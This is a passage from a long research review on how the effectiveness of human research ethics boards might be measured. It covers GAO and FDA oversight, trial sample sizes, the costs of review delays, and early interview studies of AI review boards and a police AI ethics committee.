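Few boards faced penalties. The FDA restricted eight boards, for example by ordering them to stop approving new studies or suspend enrolment, and OHRP imposed no restrictions during those 12 years. Two organisations chose to close their boards after inspections.

When the FDA did send warnings or impose restrictions, the most common faults were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. SACHRP, the advisory committee, noted in 2023 that FDA inspectors are unlikely to cite a board for misjudging risks and benefits and concentrate on what is easier to quantify, such as whether enough members attended. The recorded meetings suggest that inspectors should not be lenient about this judgment, since boards left out the comparison of risks and benefits more often than any other topic.

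Inspectors do sometimes examine the substance of a board's decision. GAO describes a trial called SUPPORT, in which 22 American sites compared two levels of oxygen for premature babies between 2004 and 2009, both within professional guidelines. The researchers wanted to know which level would better prevent an eye disease that can cause blindness. Babies who received less oxygen had less of the disease, but significantly more of them died. OHRP opened an inspection of the lead site in 2011 and concluded in 2013 that the consent documents the site's board had approved did not describe all the reasonably foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death with less oxygen.

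OHRP then paused its enforcement while it decided how boards should define a foreseeable risk. It published draft guidance in 2014 but had not finished it by January 2023. In the meantime, the American Academy of Pediatrics changed its guidelines to favour more oxygen because of the trial's findings. A death in a study is, by itself, a poor measure of how well the board did its job. In this case, the babies were receiving levels of oxygen that doctors already used, and the dispute was over whether their parents knew enough about the risks to decide.

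Even simple counts of a board's work can be wrong. The agencies choose which boards to inspect partly by the number of protocols each one reports. GAO found 96 organisations that had reported identical numbers for all their boards, 301 boards in total. One organisation with eight boards had entered its total protocol count for each one. OHRP does not verify these numbers.

### Accreditation and quality scores

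Boards can also pay for an outside review. About 200 American organisations are accredited by AAHRPP, a non-governmental body, compared with about 1,800 that run IRBs. Applicants first compare their policies with AAHRPP's standards. Peers then visit to review the policies and interview staff about them. GAO puts the initial cost at roughly $13,000 to $91,000, depending on the number of protocols, with yearly fees after that. Some of the experts and officials GAO interviewed objected that the process concentrates on paperwork, and that reviewers neither audit the board's meetings or decisions nor speak to research participants.

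An AAHRPP adviser told the 2024 webinar that the process covers far more than regulatory compliance. According to OHRP and FDA, her evidence included a 2021 survey of administrators at accredited organisations. AAHRPP contacted 253 of them and 103 replied, of whom 73 percent said that accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. People who chose accreditation and worked to get it are likely to think well of it, so the survey is weak evidence that it protects participants. CARE-Q, a cheaper network set up by the University of California and Stanford, does have visiting peers observe meetings. Its co-chair acknowledged that a visit is a snapshot and does not take account of participants' experience.

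*Institutional review boards in Saudi Arabia* reports a self-assessment survey in which 26 boards averaged 150 points out of 200. Twenty-three said they evaluated whether risks were reasonable in relation to benefits, but only nine said they evaluated how researchers would keep data confidential, so a respectable average can hide a basic omission. Self-reports may also be wrong. The American boards would presumably have said that they weigh risks against benefits too, though the recordings showed otherwise.

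*Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* gives figures that one Thai university committee collected about itself. On average, 11 members attended meetings about clinical studies, meetings lasted three hours, and investigators waited about 30 days for a first response to a protocol that needed a full meeting. These figures are useful to a manager, but a board could match all of them while approving dangerous studies.

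American boards mostly measure the same things. Of the 11 organisations GAO selected for interviews, nine collected performance data, mainly the number of reviews, the time they took, customer satisfaction and compliance with the rules. Three tracked problems such as unexpected risks to participants or complaints from them. Only one surveyed participants about their experience, and it did not survey those at outside institutions whose research it reviewed. Other boards explained that they have no contact details for participants at such sites.

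Researchers have had similar priorities. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2015) found 198 papers on research ethics review, of which 147 assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants. GAO cites this review and three others, including a review of the instruments for assessing board quality, as evidence that nobody has a validated measure of how well boards protect participants.

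### The search for a measure of protection

The lack of such a measure is an old complaint. In 1998 the health department's inspector general recommended that federal agencies meet with IRBs to discuss how to measure their performance. In 2011 a presidential commission called for systematic ways to assess protections. GAO returned to the question in 2023 and recommended that OHRP and the FDA bring together people with a stake in research to examine the options. The options it listed included peer audits of meetings, surveys of participants, and mock protocols to test whether a board can spot the main ethical problems.

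SACHRP answered that October. It rated each possible standard by whether the government could feasibly adopt it, whether anyone could measure it, and whether it concerned procedure or ethical substance. Compliance with regulations rated well on feasibility because inspectors were already checking it. The committee also considered a standard of reasonableness, which a board meets if it justifies its decisions, explains any departure from earlier ones and avoids clear mistakes. This standard is closer to a board's purpose, but the committee thought it would be very difficult to quantify.

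SACHRP regarded inspections, peer review and training as proxies, and warned that performance measures can lead boards to neglect whatever isn't measured, as schools do when they teach to a test. For the short term, it still recommended more money for these existing measures. It did not assess mock protocols, the option on GAO's list that comes closest to testing whether boards catch dangerous studies.

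They were also not among the four approaches at the October 2024 webinar, which OHRP and the FDA organised around checks on studies after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experiences, and the quality of boards' deliberations. According to OHRP and the FDA, the moderator, Holly Taylor of the National Institutes of Health, concluded that speakers had identified some components of effectiveness but that nobody yet knew how to measure any of them well.

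The agencies made more progress on choosing which boards to inspect. Independent boards reviewed about half of FDA-regulated clinical research, but made up less than 5 percent of the boards the agency selected for inspection in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. It calculated that doing the same for every board would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times the current number. GAO still lists all four of its 2023 recommendations as open or only partly addressed, and its latest updates on them date from 2024.

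Much of the institutional support for this work has since ended. The health department ended SACHRP on 31 March 2025, according to OHRP's *SACHRP Committee*. That July it dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, who had been in the job for six months. Defino (2025) reported in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that Klote had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a new staff member to study provisions of the revised Common Rule.

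OHRP still runs training programmes and receives incident reports from institutions, as its *April/May Newsletter* (2026) describes, but the department's attention has moved to loosening the rules. Gill, a critic of the planned revision of the Common Rule, says it would change what counts as undue influence on vulnerable participants. The administration argues that the present framework no longer fits modern research. Without a measure of how well the current rules protect people, neither side can show what harm or benefit looser rules would bring.

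### Why process measures take over

Process measures are easy to collect because a board already has its own minutes and dates. Measuring outcomes would require someone to find the participants, follow them for months or years, and decide which of their injuries the study had caused.

Procedural rules are also easy to audit. An inspector can quickly establish whether enough members attended a meeting, and the board can hardly dispute the answer. Whether the board weighed the risks correctly is a matter of judgement, and a regulator that penalised a board for its judgement would have to defend its own judgement. The experiments with identical applications showed that competent committees disagree about such judgements.

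Finally, a board controls its own procedures but not what happens in a clinic. At the webinar, Luke Gelinas, a senior chair at Advarra, which runs independent boards, argued that harm to participants is an unreliable guide to the quality of review. Unpredictable events can harm people in a study that the board reviewed well, and a carelessly reviewed study may harm no one.

Suppose that each participant has a 1 percent chance of serious injury after a good review and a 2 percent chance after a poor one. A study with 50 participants then has a 61 percent chance of no serious injuries after a good review (0.99⁵⁰) and a 36 percent chance after a poor one (0.98⁵⁰). A single study without injuries is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the board's review. But across 100 such studies, we would expect about 50 injuries if the reviews were good and 100 if they were poor, and chance would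 very rarely produce so large a difference.

Gelinas is therefore right about single studies, but his point about chance is much weaker across large numbers of studies. Comparing boards fairly is harder. A board at a cancer hospital will see more deaths than one that reviews psychology experiments, however well it does its job. Federal agencies faced this objection when revising the Common Rule. According to GAO, they considered requiring investigators to report adverse events (any medical problems participants have during a study) to a central database. OHRP officials thought the database could have been used to compare boards. Many commenters doubted that data from such varied sources would support general conclusions, and the agencies left the proposal out of the final rule.

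Their doubts were reasonable, since a raw count of adverse events would have made boards with sicker patients look worse. But a database that also recorded the type of study, the patients' condition and the number enrolled would have allowed comparisons between similar trials. Without it, the only numbers available were those boards produce about themselves. An AI oversight body that decides what to publish about itself has the same reasons to count its reviews.

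### How a focus on speed can distort review

Turnaround time is among the most popular process measures, but it can easily conflict with good decisions, because the quickest way to shorten a review is to ask fewer questions. In the 2009 undercover test, the board that approved the fake device would have scored better on speed than the two that asked hard questions.

A slow review is not necessarily a careful one either. A protocol can wait in a queue for weeks without anyone reading it, or go back and forth over punctuation. Penn State University found that when its staff handled applications faster, researchers took longer to respond, according to OHRP and FDA. The university then looked at where researchers were going wrong and wrote clearer guidance. Improvements like this can save time without reducing scrutiny, and so can moving routine checks from board members to staff, as Lidz suggests.

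A manager who sees only the average number of days cannot tell these kinds of speed apart. Brief discussion is also ambiguous. It may mean that members were careless or, as *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out, that the proposal was straightforward. A board that publishes its turnaround time should therefore also publish information about its decisions, such as how many seriously flawed test protocols it caught.

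### When a process measure is worth having

Some procedures, most clearly informed consent, are worth protecting whether or not they prevent injuries. Including an outside member and barring people with a conflict of interest from voting also make the board's decision fairer to participants, who don't attend the meeting. An inspector who checks for these procedures is therefore checking part of what the public wants from a board.

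Good minutes also have practical value, because nobody can judge a board's reasoning without a record of it. Researchers discovered this when they tried to work out why some English committees had refused the herbal medicine trial. So the FDA's complaints about minutes are less trivial than they look, provided that somebody reads the minutes to judge the quality of the decisions.

Gelinas proposed, roughly, that evaluators ask whether a board, given the information it had, was justified in concluding that a study kept risks low and that the remaining risks were reasonable. This still measures process, but it measures the part most likely to matter for safety, and a board would not lose marks for bad luck. It would require expert reviewers, who would sometimes disagree. Several could score each decision separately, without knowing how the study turned out, so that their disagreement would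 at least be visible.

A process measure can also stand in for harm if someone has shown that the two are correlated. Doctors accept blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint because trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. For boards, the equivalent would be evidence that higher-scoring boards catch more of the flaws planted in test cases, or that participants in their studies suffer fewer avoidable injuries than participants in similar studies elsewhere. Nobody seems to have such evidence for the measures in use. OHRP and FDA officials told GAO that nothing indicates that accreditation improves a board's quality, and FDA officials said the same about certifying its staff.

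A researcher could record board meetings again, as was done at the ten medical centres, and then follow the approved studies, comparing injuries in those where the board discussed a gap in the safety plan with injuries in those where it did not. The comparison would have to adjust for how dangerous each study was to begin with, because members probably talk more about risk when there is more of it. Otherwise, the studies that boards discussed most carefully could have the most injuries.

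## Studies of harm to participants and of the costs of review

Almost nobody has followed participants to see whether better review leads to fewer injuries. Two literature reviews of the evidence on how well boards work found no study that measured prevented harm.

### What the literature reviews found

Abbott and Grady's 2011 review covered 43 studies of American IRBs and left out opinions of how boards perform. It concluded that data on the risks participants actually experience would help settle what boards should be expected to achieve.

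The larger review, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, searched the English-language literature up to March 2014. None of its 198 papers reported a controlled trial of ethics review, randomised or otherwise. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none gave a working definition of either. One of the 16, which offered boards a self-assessment tool, stated that no standard could measure how well participants were being protected. It used indirect measures instead, such as whether a board had written policies.

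The papers measured some outcomes much more often than others. Fifty-four measured how long review took and 24 measured its cost, one of them by counting the sheets of paper a committee used. Of the 92 papers that reported surveys, 63 surveyed board members and four surveyed research participants.

Only two papers followed anything over time. In one, Denham and colleagues traced the projects a British committee approved between 1970 and 1978, and found that 43 percent had finished, 20 percent had been abandoned, 3 percent were suspended and 26 percent were still running. These figures don't cover what happened to the participants. Another team had trouble getting ethical approval to follow approved trials because it did not plan to ask the trials' investigators for consent to read their applications.

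No outcome study from 2023 to 2026 seems to have filled the gap. Penn LDI's *Evaluating Quality Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes an analysis of ten tools for rating boards, which found that the tools focus on structure and process and generally neglect what happens to participants. *Science Is the Thing* (2025) examines how much protection is enough and at what cost, but argues from historical and modern cases. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a policy brief from the philanthropic funder Arnold Ventures, still recommends that the FDA bring people together to develop ways of assessing boards, as GAO recommended in 2023.

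People involved in ethics review have long believed that it works. In an older American survey summarised by the National Academies, between 96 and 99 percent of board members and researchers agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent. Many of the same researchers thought that boards made judgements they were not qualified to make (43 percent in biomedicine and 49 percent in the behavioural sciences). The near-unanimous agreement is some evidence that review works, since researchers had reasons to resent the boards. But respondents could not know how many participants would have been hurt without review, so their agreement cannot replace a comparison group.

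### Why prevented harm is hard to measure

Finding that comparison group is the hardest part. American law doesn't require review of some research, such as GAO's example of a privately funded study of a new surgical technique. Injuries in such studies could in principle show what happens without a board, but boards review much of this research anyway. Cato Institute's *Pathologies Institutional Review Boards*, a 2007 critique, reports that nearly 80 percent of the projects before the University of Chicago's social science board were privately funded, personally funded or unfunded. Leading medical journals also generally require board approval. The few studies that still escape review are therefore unusual, and their injury rates would reflect whatever makes them unusual as well as the lack of review.

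Records of harm are poor too. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, quotes a 2004 complaint by Emanuel and colleagues that nobody could say how many people were taking part in American research, how many suffered serious and unexpected adverse events, or how many died because of it. Records of prevented harm are no better. Simon Whitney, a doctor and critic of the boards, wrote in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten that no national database shows how many proposals boards have rejected as abusive, and that he knew of no board that tries to keep track.

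Even when a death is well documented, it can be hard to tell whether better review would have prevented it. In 1996 Nicole Wan, a participant in a University of Rochester study, died after staff accidentally gave her too much lidocaine, an anaesthetic, while examining her airways. A board could have asked for a stated maximum dose, but it could not have supervised the procedure. Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. Investigators later found that researchers had not told him of all the known risks, and that breaches of the protocol and failures to report adverse events had gone uncorrected. Better review might have helped with the disclosure of risks, but the other problems arose mostly after approval.

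Other safeguards act at the same time as the board. Sponsors check the science, safety committees monitor incoming data, and researchers now get more training in ethics than they did in the 1960s. SACHRP thought the old abuses had been resolved or at least lessened, but it called the evidence anecdotal and could not tell how much of the improvement was due to boards. It concluded that the harm a board averts is difficult to measure without a randomised trial or something like it.

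Deterrence does not show up in a board's files, and it would also be hard to measure in a trial that exempted a few applications from review. Researchers who have spent their careers under review would go on writing careful protocols for some time, so the trial would show little difference between the groups even if most of review's benefit came from deterrence. Stephen Rosenfeld similarly argues in *Institutional Review Board Assessment* that any study of a single board would greatly underestimate the lasting effect of the whole system.

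People also disagree about what should count as a success. Hunter describes a New Zealand committee that made more trouble for an international study than committees elsewhere did. The researchers thought it overzealous, but it may equally have been the only committee that protected its participants, and Hunter argues that no readily available fact would settle the question. For physical harm, at least, counting injuries could settle it if there were enough participants.

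### The proposal to run a trial

*The IRB Review System*, an article by psychologists in the APS Observer in 2001, proposed that for one year a board approve a random half of its applications without reading them, review the others as usual, and compare the problems that arose in the two sets of studies. The psychologists doubted there would be any difference. They also rejected counting the problems a board finds on paper, because many of those problems might never have hurt anyone.

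Resnik (2015) made a more measured version of this argument in *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness*. Resnik argued that further research on boards' membership, staffing, speed and consistency will never show whether boards work unless it also collects data on participants' welfare and rights. Resnik recommended collecting these data through randomised controlled trials or prospective cohort studies. A cohort study would follow participants in studies that had received different kinds of review, without assigning the review at random.

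Rosenfeld replies that it would be very difficult or impossible to expose participants to research with no review. He also thinks the trial would measure the wrong thing. The regulations ask boards to weigh risks against benefits, so a board doing its job will approve some studies in which people get hurt.

The practical objection rules out the 2001 design for risky research but not most of Resnik's proposal, because a trial does not need an unreviewed group. It could randomly assign studies to ordinary review or review with an added safety checklist, to one board or two, or, when the rules allow either, to a full board meeting or a single reviewer. Nobody in such a trial would get less protection than the law requires. The result would show what the extra review adds, which would help institutions decide how much review to require, since none of them is free to abolish its board. Researchers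 have randomised inspections in other fields on the same principle.

The objection that harm is the wrong outcome for judging boards also has a partial answer. An evaluator can compare the number of injuries in a study with the number expected given its design and its patients' condition. Luke Gelinas warned the 2024 webinar against judging boards by harm, but in the discussion afterwards, according to OHRP and FDA, he suggested asking in retrospect whether adverse events had occurred at a higher rate than expected.

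A cohort study would be cheaper than a trial, but its results would be easier to misread because boards probably look hardest at the riskiest studies. In one cohort described in the scoping review, studies whose researchers had exchanged more correspondence with an ethics committee were less likely to be published. The correspondence may have discouraged the researchers, or the committee may have written more letters about weak studies that would have gone unpublished anyway.

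### How many participants a trial would need

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 10,000 participants suffer a serious injury under ordinary review, and that better review would cut this to 8. In over a quarter of trials comparing the two, with 10,000 people in each group, the group with better review would have more injuries by chance alone.

Statisticians usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, called 80 percent power, and a 5 percent chance of a false positive if there is no difference. For two groups with injury rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

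*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0008, the formula gives a sample size of about 353,000 people in each group, or about 700,000 in all.

Published rates of serious harm in early-stage trials are higher than 10 in 10,000, which helps. Emanuel and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2015 on 11,028 healthy volunteers who took experimental drugs in Pfizer's early trials. There were 34 serious adverse events, or about 31 per 10,000 people, and no deaths. In early-stage cancer trials, where the patients are already very ill and the drugs are often toxic, Horstmann and colleagues (2005) put deaths from the treatment at 0.49 percent, or 49 per 10,000. The table applies the same formula to these rates and to two easier targets:

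| Outcome | Ordinary review | Better review | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury, illustrative rate | 10 per 10,000 | 8 per 10,000 | 353,000 |
| Serious adverse event, healthy volunteers | 31 per 10,000 | 24.8 per 10,000 | 114,000 |
| Death from treatment, early cancer trials | 49 per 10,000 | 39.2 per 10,000 | 72,000 |
| Serious injury, halved | 10 per 10,000 | 5 per 10,000 | 47,000 |
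| Participant understands the main risk | 60% | 70% | 353 |

Even at the healthy volunteers' rate, the trial would need about 20 times as many people as Pfizer's data included. The assumed benefit is also optimistic, because many adverse events come from drug effects that nobody could have predicted, and no board can prevent those. If a fifth of the events were avoidable and better review prevented half of those, the total would fall by 10 percent, and the trial would need about 480,000 people in each group.

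The numbers rise again because participants come in clusters. People in the same study share a drug, a protocol and a research team, so their outcomes are not independent. The usual correction multiplies the sample by a design effect:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people in each cluster, and *ρ* measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers') to 1 (identical). Suppose the trial randomly assigns whole studies of 50 participants each, and *ρ* is 0.01. The design effect is then 1.49, and the sample size in the first row of the table rises to about 526,000 people per group, or about 21,000 studies in total. That is roughly the number of registered clinical studies recruiting in the United States in October 2022, according to GAO.

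Assigning whole boards would be even harder. If each board oversaw 1,000 participants during the trial and *ρ* was only 0.001, the required sample would double, and the trial would need about 1,400 of the country's approximately 2,300 boards.

So a single university could not run a large enough version of Resnik's trial if the outcome is serious injury and the expected benefit is modest. A national trial could still rule out a very large benefit, since detecting a halving of the injury rate takes less than a seventh of the sample needed for a modest one. As the last row of the table shows, a trial with about 700 people in total (more if they were clustered) could detect a ten-point improvement in participants' understanding. The rarity of serious injuries is no reason for not having run that trial.

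Even a board with no serious injuries among 1,000 participants could have a true rate as high as about 30 per 10,000.

### The move to a single board

When the government changes the rules for some studies and not others, researchers can sometimes get the benefits of a trial without running one. In the United States, for example, the National Institutes of Health announced in 2016 that a study it funds at several sites should have one ethics board for all of them, and the policy took effect in 2018. Since 2020, a similar requirement has applied to most health department research involving more than one institution.

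The change makes it possible to test how much protection the extra local reviews had provided. If several boards catch flaws that one would miss, injuries in multi-site studies should have risen after the change, or fallen more slowly than elsewhere. An evaluator could compare studies that had to switch with similar studies that did not, such as privately funded multi-site trials, over the years before and after 2018. Suppose that serious injuries fell from 30 to 27 per 10,000 participants in the studies that switched and from 30 to 25 in the others. The switch would then be associated with two extra serious injuries per 10,000 participants.

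Nobody seems to have done this comparison. Researchers have measured speed instead. IFP, a think tank that wants faster review, describes a trial called INVESTED, which compared two flu vaccines in people with heart disease. Hospitals that handed review over to a central board got approval in 81 days on average, against 121 days for the others. They also reported higher costs and more administrative work at first, because the process was new to them, and some continued parts of their own review. IFP calls the early results of the single-board policy positive. The results are positive for approval times, but they would have looked the same if the central board had missed a serious danger that a local one would have caught.

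The comparison would have weaknesses. The pandemic disrupted trials just as the 2020 rule took effect, many privately funded trials already used a central board, and institutions that continued their own reviews would reduce the difference between the groups. The comparison would also measure the value of a tenth or twentieth review, which may be close to zero even if the first review is very valuable. A finding of no extra injuries would therefore support the single-board policy but would not show that boards are useless.

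Studying an earlier change would reveal more about how strict review should be. Between 1998 and 2002 the health department suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, for failing to follow the rules on review. Universities across the country then hired compliance staff and tightened their procedures, according to IFP. Comparing injuries at the eight institutions before and after the tightening would give some hint of what it achieved, but nobody seems to have collected the necessary injury records from the 1990s.

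### What review costs

Delay is the best-documented burden of ethics review. Hunter reports that applications in New South Wales in 2012 spent an average of 77 days in review (range 33 to 165). On average, the committee had the application for 45 days and the researchers, presumably answering questions, had it for 32. The American cases that IFP collected involved much longer delays. In one, researchers wanted to study a rare disease using samples already stored in a biobank, which usually qualifies for a quick review or none. Their university made them work through a staff writer, who took six months to produce a first draft, and approval took two and a half years.

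Such cases show that things can go badly wrong, but IFP was looking for them, so we can learn little from them about the typical study. IFP's comparison between institutional and independent boards is also weak. It relies heavily on data from one veterans' hospital between 2009 and 2011, which it compares with the timelines that independent boards publish about themselves. As Rosenfeld points out, boards start counting review time at different points, and nobody adjusts the figures for the difficulty of the studies.

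IFP argues from this evidence that researchers should be free to choose their own board, so that boards compete on speed, clarity and rigour. Independent boards' share of American research on investigational drugs had already nearly doubled between 2012 and 2021. Competition would probably shorten queues, but it would also make it easier to shop for a lenient board, as the GAO's undercover investigators did in 2009. Sponsors can compare boards on speed much more easily than on how well they protect people.

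The total size of the burden remains unclear. Silberman and Kahn, in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, concluded that the burden is real but that, except for studies needing approval from several local boards, the evidence is too thin to estimate its size or to base reforms on. The University of Pennsylvania, which has a research group on ethics oversight, calls the burdens "well-studied" and the benefits neglected. Both descriptions are fair, because many papers have measured review times or recorded complaints, but few did so in a way that allows their results to be added up.

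Measures of delay miss the studies that review prevents and the people it keeps out of others. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* looked at 67 hospitals that had considered joining an international study in lower- and middle-income countries. Boards would waive individual consent at 82 percent of the hospitals that joined and 47 percent of those that did not. They required a legal review at 24 percent of the hospitals that joined and 52 percent of the others. Stricter boards may have kept hospitals out, but hospitals with stricter boards may also have had less money or fewer research staff. If the boards were responsible, the study produced less information about patients at those hospitals, and complaints and injury reports would not show that loss.

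### The estimate of lives lost to delay

If a treatment saves lives, delaying the trial that proves it will cost some. Whitney and the lawyer Carl Schneider tried in 2011 to calculate how many. Their example was ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. British doctors could enrol a patient after little more than mentioning the research, whereas American patients had to sign a form of 1,750 words. Britain enrolled about 6,000 people and the United States about 400. Whitney and Schneider followed the trial's own investigators in blaming the American consent rules, and estimated the cost in four steps:

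1. **Patients who could benefit.** American hospitals admitted 760,000 people with heart attacks in 1987. Data from the 1990s suggested that 31 percent were suitable for the treatment, which makes about 19,633 a month.
2. **Lives saved per patient.** In the trial, the treatment lowered the death rate by 5.6 percentage points.
3. **Length of the delay.** The United States enrolled 12 people a month and Britain 177. If the Americans had matched the British, the trial would have finished eight months earlier.
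4. **Uptake.** Fewer than 1 percent of American cardiologists used such drugs before the trial, and 76 percent of suitable patients were getting them by 1998, a rise of about 75 points.

*19,633 patients a month × 5.6% × 8 months × 75% ≈ 6,500 deaths*

(The published total is 6,538, while these rounded figures multiply to 6,597.) The total depends heavily on the third step, the length of the delay. The trial's investigators thought the delay was six months. It was 20 months if we assume that the Americans could have matched Britain's enrolment per head of population. The total is about 3,600 deaths with the lowest plausible value at every step, and about 20,500 with the highest.

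An older Australian estimate used a cruder method. Christie and colleagues noted that improving survival saves about 360 more Australians from cancer each year, and that ethics review had delayed one cancer trial by two months. Since two months is a sixth of a year, they concluded that the delay causes about 60 deaths a year. This assumes that delaying one trial delays all progress against cancer, including progress from better screening and research abroad.

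Hunter makes three objections to Whitney and Schneider's estimate. The first is that they blame regulation for something that ethics requires. Researchers ought to get informed consent whether or not a board makes them, so boards are not responsible for the time this takes. He is right about consent itself, but it does not follow that the consent form had to be 1,750 words long. In his comment on Astral Codex Ten, Whitney cites an experiment by Epstein and Lasagna in which people who read a short form understood the study better, and were more likely to realise that the drug might be dangerous, than people who read a longer one. If a shorter form would have informed the patients better and enrolled them faster, the extra delay had no benefit. Nobody knows how much of the eight months was delay of this kind.

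Hunter also objects that ISIS-2 was exceptional. Most trials do not discover a treatment that saves thousands of lives, and delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider agree that trials like ISIS-2 are rare. They proposed adding up the lives lost by delaying each successful trial in a given year and counting the failures as zero, which would solve the problem. But no one has done this, and until someone does, it is a mistake to multiply the ISIS-2 figure by the number of trials that boards delay. Hunter calculates that applying the figure to the 77-day average in New South Wales would give 2,087 deaths for a single trial, which cannot be true of most trials.

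His last objection is that researchers who are waiting for approval work on something else, so review delays particular projects without reducing the total amount of research, and roughly as many lives are saved overall. This is true if researchers have a backlog of approved projects and are limited by their own time, but not if each step has to wait for the one before. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials, and a company cannot begin the third while a board is still considering the second. Suppose that each phase loses two months to review, and that the drug has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives a year. The expected loss is half a year × 1,000 × 10 percent, or 50 lives, even if the researchers were busy with other work in the meantime. The objection also doesn't apply to ISIS-2, where the delay came from slow enrolment in a trial that was already running.

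The method is sound, and there is one striking example. Delay can cause far more deaths than an ordinary trial causes injuries, but how often it does so is unknown. Later critics have made much stronger claims. According to Astral Codex Ten's review, Whitney's book *From Oversight to Overkill* claims that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Estimating the first number would require knowing how many participants would have died under the looser system, which nobody knows. The second depends on how many treatments like the one in ISIS-2 the boards have delayed.

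### Why a board must be judged on net harm

Critics who count only the patients who died waiting, and defenders who count only the participants a board protected, are each using half of the same sum:

*net harm averted = harm prevented among participants − harm caused by review, to participants and to everyone else*

Hunter defends the boards but accepts that they must prevent more harm than they cause. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that each year a board prevents two deaths among its participants and delays by two months a treatment that would save 30 lives a year. The delay causes five deaths, so the board causes three more deaths a year than it prevents. Now suppose that once in 20 years the same board also stops a trial that would have killed 100 people. That prevents another five deaths a year on average, so the board now prevents two more deaths a year than it causes.

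The result depends on two rare events, a breakthrough that the board delays and a disaster that it stops. A year or two of ordinary studies would probably include neither, so an evaluator has to estimate how common they are, for instance by testing whether boards catch disastrous protocols and by calculating the harm that delay caused for every treatment that proved to save lives.

Some people reject this calculation altogether. *Human Subjects Research Ethics Protections Should Not Be Dilluted* (2011), a reply to Whitney and Schneider in the religious magazine First Things, argues that protecting participants has always mattered more than speed since the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazi experiments, and that weighing the two against each other is a sign of growing utilitarianism in medicine. There is a good reason for this objection. Researchers are responsible for what they do to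 a participant in a way that they are not responsible for a heart attack, and a participant injured without proper consent has been used for other people's benefit.

But the objection mainly changes how much weight each death should get, and the deaths still need to be counted. In the first version of the example, five patients die because of the board and two participants are saved, so anyone who thinks a participant's death is at least two and a half times as bad as a patient's would keep the board. Someone who refuses to trade one against the other at any rate should still prefer the faster of two boards that protect participants equally well. Hunter and his opponents agree on this. He wants institutions to remove any delay that is unlikely to improve decisions, such as repeated review of one study by several committees.

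## Interviews and case studies of AI review boards

Research on AI oversight bodies is newer than research on ethics boards and consists mostly of interviews, surveys and accounts of single committees. These studies can trace whether a committee's advice reached the people building a system and whether those people acted on it. But the studies rarely have a comparison group, so they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the committee.

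### What boards count as success

When Hadley and colleagues asked people who work with AI how they would judge a review board, nearly all of them struggled to answer. Four of the eight boards in the study had no measure of success. The other four used these:

| Board | Measure of success | Could it track harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Approvals | No |
| Health (same board) | Issues caught before deployment | Partly, if someone records how serious they were and how many the board missed |
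| Health | Registered tools, reviews, results of reviews | No, but they can show how many tools the board never saw |
| Finance | Overdue findings that still need fixing | Partly, because they show whether teams repair known faults |
| Finance | No public failures | Yes, but only harm that becomes public |

Four boards had no measure, including all three that lacked the power to stop a project. The group is small, so this may be a coincidence, but boards that can only advise have the most reason to check whether people follow their advice.

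The number of faults a board catches is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a board catches 30 faults one year and 10 the next. The developers may have learned to avoid faults, or the reviewers may have become careless. An evaluator could tell these apart only by knowing how many faults there were to find, for instance by planting some. The number of overdue findings comes closer to measuring adoption, but a board can reduce it by extending deadlines or raising fewer findings.

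An absence of public failures is weak evidence that a board reduces harm. If a company without a board had a 20 percent chance of a public failure each year, it would still have a 51 percent chance of getting through three years without one (0.8³). Counting public failures also misses harm that nobody traces to the system, such as when a biased model wrongly ranks a patient as low priority. One interviewee suggested similar measures, a strong brand and not being sued.

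No interviewee could say what level of any measure would count as success. Two wanted to count the mistakes their reviews had caught, but had only anecdotes. One interviewee said that staff working on responsible AI are often among the first to be fired, because nobody sees the failures they prevent and they score badly on measures of coding output. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit.

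Reviews also take time. In finance, a low-risk model could get approval almost at once and a complex one in two weeks to a month. One health interviewee described a process of more than a year for tools used with electronic health records. Seven people said others in their organisation thought this kind of governance lost money because it slowed development. Without a measure of benefit, a board can't show that the delay was worth it.

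Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective ways for an organisation to govern AI, but their interviews support only the weaker claim that people in the field like them. Seven of the people who thought a board would be promising did not have one. The team also sought out people likely to take part in responsible AI work, recruiting some of them at a conference on fairness and accountability. Most interviewees were technical staff, who may not know what happens to a model after it leaves their team. The interviews took place in 2023, and only three of the 17 interviewees discussed using generative AI in their work.

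### A police committee and the tools it reviewed

In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues were able to check some of what their interviewees told them because the committee they studied publishes most of its papers. The English force West Midlands Police and the area's elected police and crime commissioner set up the committee in 2019. It meets about every three months to advise on tools built mainly by the force's data science team. It can recommend approval, changes or rejection, but the chief constable decides.

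The researchers interviewed ten committee members, six people from the police and the data science team, and ten community representatives. They also read the minutes. They had selected six projects to examine, but only two were live, and confidentiality rules kept them from seeing one of those. They observed the other and a tool for forecasting seasonal crime, which was not one of the six.

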